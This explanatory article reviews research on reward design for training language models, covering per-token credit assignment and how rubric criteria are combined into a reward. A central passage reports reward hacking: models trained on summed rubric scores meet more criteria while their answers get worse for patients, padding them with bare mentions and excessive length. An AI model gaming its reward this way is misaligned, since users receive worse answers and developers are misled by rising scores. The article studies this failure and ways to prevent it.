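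*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies this idea to every token. A standard reward model is trained to score only complete answers, so its scores partway through an answer are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two training penalties, one for differences between intermediate scores and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens. The score at each token then approximates the expected final score given the text so far. A token's credit is the change it makes to that expectation, and the credits always add up to the final score, as with reward defined as a change in utility.

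In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the remaining numbers, which are correct. The credit for the next number, 13, depends on whether an 8 or a 10 came before it, so the credits add up to the total but are not additively separable.

They also depend on which model writes the rest. If that model usually corrects its mistakes, a mistake barely lowers the expected score. Nikulkov accepts that the score partway through is a forecast, not a measure of how good the text is so far. If the forecasts were exact, the average credit across possible next tokens, weighted by their probability, would be zero, so a token would earn credit only for being better than expected. In practice this holds only approximately. Still, given the first half of each of two answers, the largest model picked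 the better answer 88.9 per cent of the time, up from 60.1 per cent with standard training, and it was just as accurate on complete answers.

A different problem arises when an answer receives several rewards. A database query may have the right format but return the wrong result. Developers often spread each reward evenly over all the tokens, although most tokens have little to do with most rewards. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, instead give each token the weight

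w = (1 − β) + β × (relevance of this token / average relevance),

where β sets how much of the reward follows relevance. To measure relevance, they run the model over its own answer twice, with and without the information used to check that reward, and compare its predictions at each token. Suppose β is 0.5, the format earns a credit of +1 per token on average and the wrong result −1:

| | Opening tag | Command | Table | Column (wrong) | Total |
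|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Result | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4 |
| Both, weighted | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Both, spread evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights average 1, so the totals stay the same, but the model would learn nothing from this answer if the credit were spread evenly. Zhai and colleagues' method changes only where the credit goes. On database queries, it raised average accuracy modestly, from 67.3 to 68.6 per cent for a smaller model and from 71.6 to 73.2 per cent for a larger one.

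Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that training a model on a reward and picking the best of many answers produce increasingly similar text as answers get longer. They assume that the reward is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on two neighbouring stretches of text. This assumption is reasonable for a penalty on repeated words, but not for a proof in which step 40 relies on a mistake in step 2, unless each stretch is long enough to include both steps.

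Step scores are also spreading from maths to tasks in which a language model acts over many turns. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (November 2026) uses a general-purpose model to judge each action and adds its score to the credit based on the final outcome. Unlike changes in expected reward, these scores need not add up to any particular total, so a series of sensible-looking actions could earn credit without completing the task.

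## Scoring answers against a checklist of criteria

Many requests to a language model, such as a patient's question about chest pain, have no single right answer to check. For these, developers often write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for the particular question. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is normally a weighted sum of its verdicts:

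R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights, and a negative total counts as 0.

Anyone can look up which criteria an answer missed, which is a real advantage over a single unexplained score. But the sum also lets criteria compensate for each other. Suppose the rubric for the chest-pain question has six criteria of equal weight:

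- A: tells the patient to call an ambulance
- B: explains what to do until it arrives
- C: lists what to tell the crew
- D: names possible causes
- E: describes the tests a hospital would do
- F: avoids jargon

An answer that meets every criterion except A scores 5/6 = 0.83, while one that meets A and three others scores 4/6 = 0.67, even though the second answer is the one that might save the patient's life.

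A higher weight on A can correct this ranking. With any weight above 5, every answer that meets A scores higher than every answer that doesn't, and the score is still a sum. But training depends on more than the ranking. A model that never recommends an ambulance still gets the same number of points as before for each of the other criteria it learns to meet, and avoiding jargon is much easier to learn than recognizing an emergency. Under a sum, advice on what to tell the crew counts as much in an answer that never mentions calling them as in one that does. Kagan calls this mistake the additive fallacy.

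### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to maximize such sums on medical questions, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using two scores. *Coverage* is the weighted share of a long list of question-specific criteria that an answer meets. It is the kind of score the training maximized and the kind developers usually publish. *Appropriateness* uses about two physician-written criteria per question, which the researchers kept out of training. These concern whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular patient, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

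Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat experiment, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. The trained model also wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One of these was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

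The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores. Its verdicts match physicians' almost as well as the average physician's do (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard accuracy measure). The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8 points and coverage rose by 18. With a judge from a third family, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The researchers also had two judges compare whole answers without a rubric, and they chose the untrained model's answer in 66 and 94 per cent of the pairs they could decide. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, at least among AI judges.

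### Length, weights and grouping

To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature of the training at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a weak KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
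| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Sum, with an added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Answers that were 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length probably wasn't the main reason appropriateness fell. Giving critical criteria extra weight didn't help either. That isn't surprising, since each question has about 30 criteria and an answer can make up for missing one of weight 3 by meeting four ordinary ones. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model departs from its original behaviour, restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

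Changing the aggregation did help. The researchers sorted the criteria into groups without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points.

The sum is only partly responsible for the reversal. The last row of the table keeps the sum and adds one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. That recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. Mahmoud and colleagues, who had found the same reversal earlier in 2026, attributed it to rubrics that leave out important failures, and this result partly supports them. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. But a designer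 who wants appropriate answers can add such a criterion, and should probably try this before anything more elaborate.

### ProRubric

The method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, *ProRubric*, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. If qᵢ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion i and Wₖ is the total weight of group k, the reward is

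R = (W₁ × product of the qᵢ in group 1 + W₂ × product of the qᵢ in group 2 + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …).

If an answer misses one criterion, the product for that criterion's group is zero. A language model sorts the criteria into groups once, before training. It also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that makes an answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency, possible diagnoses, expected tests and clear communication. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

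Grouping criteria changes how much the expected score rises when a model learns to meet one of them. In the chest-pain example, learning to meet B always adds 0.17 under the sum. If A, B and C form one group with half the weight, learning to meet B adds 0.5 times the probability that the answer also meets A and C. Suppose the model meets each criterion independently, C 90 per cent of the time and A 10 per cent. Learning to meet B then adds only 0.045. But once the model meets both B and C 90 per cent of the time, learning to meet A adds 0.405, more than twice as much as under the sum.

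The researchers checked these incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording the change in reward on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

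An answer scores much higher under the sum if it replaces its key advice with a bare mention of something relevant. Under ProRubric, that swap leaves the score about the same, which is better but does little to discourage it. Deleting the advice may lower the score so little because many of these answers were already failing the group of criteria it belonged to.

After training with ProRubric, coverage was 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8. Both are higher than after training on the sum, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A model twice the size showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 for appropriateness before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. The main reason is that the reward still adds up across groups, so extra material still raises it. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Adding the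 criterion for appropriateness to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, and a weak KL penalty raised it to 48.0, with coverage at 30.5.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model to imitate published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better still. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But the imitation-trained model did worse elsewhere, including a loss of 5.7 points on a medical exam on which ProRubric lost almost nothing.

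### Why the effect differs by domain

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and creative writing. To compare domains, they judged appropriateness by the same four criteria everywhere, including whether an answer contains only material that helps. The last two columns show how much the sum paid for two edits to the untrained model's answers:

| Domain | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for a bare mention | Reward for unrequested substance |
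|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Many medical criteria require only that an answer mention something, so a model can satisfy them with a brief mention. A science criterion might instead require deriving a threshold energy, and 195 of 300 edits that added only a mention left the science reward unchanged. The science model could raise its score only by adding real content, so its answers became less focused but kept their substance. One judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, while another mostly preferred the untrained model's.

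Writing doesn't fit this explanation. Its rubrics rewarded unrequested substance almost as much as the medical ones did, yet appropriateness rose. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that writing models may work new material into the text instead of tacking it on. Rubric length may also matter, since the science rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average and the others about 30. In science, ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5 points. Grouping them in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, as did rewriting them one by one without grouping.

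### Gates and dependencies

ProRubric treats every criterion in a group as indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, instead mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is

R = m × (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ),

where each score sᵢ can now lie between 0 and 1. The gate m is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise m is 1. Additional criteria therefore count only once the essential ones are in order.

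Before training, the model's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 73.5. Training it to answer questions about images with the full system raised this to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on three different training sets, while training that checked only the final answer raised it to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The system includes better ways of checking criteria as well as the gate, so these gains don't show how much the gate contributes.

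A third approach is to record which criteria depend on which. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that credit for using evidence makes little sense if the facts are wrong, and that a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only to answers that give medical advice. They have a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, its adjusted score is

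qᵢ = pᵢ × product over its prerequisites j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ],

and the reward is the weighted sum of the qᵢ. If a prerequisite holds, its factor is 1 and nothing changes. If it fails, the criterion keeps only a fraction λ of its score, which is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all.

In the chest-pain example, B and C could be strong dependents of A, since both concern the ambulance. The rules then give:

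| Rule | Meets all but A | Meets A, B, C, D | Meets A, B, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing groups ABC and DEF | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only A essential | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B and C depend on A | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Scoring by groups works badly here because it ranks the answer that omits the ambulance above one that recommends it but leaves both groups incomplete. A critical criterion in a group earns credit only if the answer also meets the group's other criteria.

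Lv and colleagues trained two models under several rules and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph, strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum over rewritten criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Soft dependencies | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The third row is a redescription, which adds each criterion's prerequisites to its text and then takes the plain sum. This achieved about half of the improvement. C, for example, would become "tells the patient to call an ambulance and lists what to tell the crew". The judge then has to decide two things in one verdict, while the graph keeps them separate. The content of the graph matters, because randomly rearranged dependencies did slightly worse than the sum on the medical benchmark. In a blind comparison, excluding ties, people preferred answers from models trained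 with soft dependencies to answers from models trained on the sum 73 per cent of the time.

### The price of all-or-nothing scoring

Strict gates did worse than the plain sum because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly decides that a prerequisite fails, a strict gate removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In cases labelled by people, strict gates kept 23 per cent of the credit that answers deserved for dependent criteria, while soft dependencies kept 65 per cent.

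One wrong verdict can ruin a good answer's score under a conjunction, just as it can when taking the minimum over reasoning steps. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. A perfect answer then gets credit for a group of ten criteria only 60 per cent of the time, while under the sum it would score 0.95 on average. Giving one verdict per group, as in ProRubric, avoids compounding separate errors, but the judge still has to notice every omission.

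Judges often fail to identify which criteria an answer violates. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, edited good answers so that each violated exactly one criterion. Two judges that went through the whole list identified that criterion, and no others, in only 27 and 34 per cent of cases. They also had the judges first pick out the suspicious branches of a rubric and then check only those. When violations were spread over several branches, this lowered one judge's success rate from 24 to 16 per cent, because the judge never checked the criteria in branches it had wrongly passed over.

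Yu and colleagues' gate works under easier conditions. Their rubrics have about three criteria per question, and for about 60 per cent of the criteria, a model extracts the relevant value from the answer and a program checks it. Even so, their specially trained judge scored 95.0 per cent of criteria correctly but only 87.3 per cent of answers.

The other drawback is a sparse reward. The training method in all these experiments compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above their average, so the model learns nothing from a question when every answer gets the same score. When ProRubric merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards. A 5 per cent chance of passing for each answer would produce about that share, since all eight would then fail 66 per cent of the time. Appropriateness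 was still 36.9, but coverage was 33.5 instead of 35.0.

Partial credit avoids much of this. ProRubric did about equally well when the judge could give each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, with appropriateness at 36.3 and coverage at 35.1. The single score from 1 to 10 also matched it. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together, so that one can affect the value of another, and strict conjunction is only one way to do that.

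### Unequal gains

Even a designer who wants a plain sum may not get the weights they chose. Some systems replace yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's confidence, measured as the log of its probability of saying "yes" minus the log of its probability of saying "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *gain*, Δ, as its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. Criteria that are clear-cut for the judge have large gains and so count for more in the sum, just as an obvious spelling mistake outweighed a subtly wrong drug dose in the opening section.

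Suppose three equally important criteria have gains of 30, 5 and 5, and unmet criteria score 0. An answer that meets the last two averages 3.3, while an answer that meets only the first averages 10. In general, if answers i and j meet Sᵢ and Sⱼ of K criteria, the difference between their rewards is

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = (average gain) × (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K + G + E.

G is the part due to unequal gains, and E is the judge's remaining noise. In the example, the first term is 4.4 and G is −11.1, so the answer that meets more criteria loses by 6.7.

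Rescaling the scores to make all gains equal made rankings worse, even when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to do it. The share of answer sets that one judge put entirely in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion. Unequal gains can also help when the better answer happens to meet the criteria with large gains. The same judge ranked 99 per cent of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer, and 86 per cent when it favoured the worse one.

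Fan and colleagues therefore limit how much any one criterion can add to the gap between two answers. For each set of answers, they estimate a typical low score and a typical high score, and clip scores that fall outside that range. If no criterion in the example could contribute more than 8, the answer that meets two criteria would win by 10 to 8 before averaging. This method ranked answers better than the alternatives they tested, and training with it gave the best result on a writing benchmark. But they define the right ranking by how many criteria each answer meets. Their correction makes the sum work as intended, so the chest-pain answer without the ambulance would still rank first.

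### Fixed answers and training

Qian and colleagues conclude that aggregation adds little once the criteria are good. They kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, changed how the scores were combined, and measured how often the better of two answers scored higher. With a flat weighted average, it did so 73.2 per cent of the time with one judge and 73.0 per cent with the other. Three alternatives, which changed the weights, combined scores branch by branch, or did both, ranged from 71.3 to 73.3 per cent.

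This is good evidence that elaborate averaging is not worth the trouble. But all the schemes they describe are weighted averages, which let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and none includes a gate or a conjunction. Their procedure for *choosing* criteria, however, uses a formula close to the minimum, so a low score on one criterion pulls down the whole set.

Even among weighted sums, the choice of weights can matter more than these results suggest. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but wins on a heading and a friendly closing. They ask a language model which of each pair of criteria is more important and calculate weights from its choices. With the verdicts on each criterion held fixed, these weights picked the better answer more often than equal weights on all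 six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On a chat benchmark that corrects for length, training with equal weights raised a small model's win rate from 16.7 to 19.1 per cent, while training with the new weights raised it to 23.5 per cent.

Aggregation is likely to matter more in training than in grading. Ordinary answers that meet many minor criteria usually meet the critical ones too, so most rules rank two such answers the same way. But training favors whatever raises the score, including answers that meet all the minor criteria and miss the critical one, and the rules rank those answers differently. In the edits to untrained answers, for example, a bare mention of something relevant raised the sum by 7.3 points but left the grouped score almost unchanged, while a paraphrase raised both by about one point.

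The imitation result also fits this explanation. Choosing the best of six finished answers by rubric score produced good training examples, while hundreds of steps of training on the sum produced undesirable behavior. However, the published answers may have come from a stronger model, which could account for some of the difference.

The aggregation rule used in training affects a model's score even when the grading uses a sum. Training with ProRubric gave higher coverage scores than training with a sum, although coverage is itself a weighted sum. Lv and colleagues' soft dependencies raised scores under HealthBench's official grading from 55.2 to 61.5.

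No experiment has yet compared these rules on both tasks. Researchers could collect answers from a model before and after training it on the sum, ask physicians which of two answers is better, and check how often each rule agrees with them. If the sum and the alternatives do equally well on answers from before training but not on those from after, then the choice of rule matters because of training. If gates and groups already do better than the sum on answers from before training, then Qian and colleagues found little difference only because they compared one kind of average with another.
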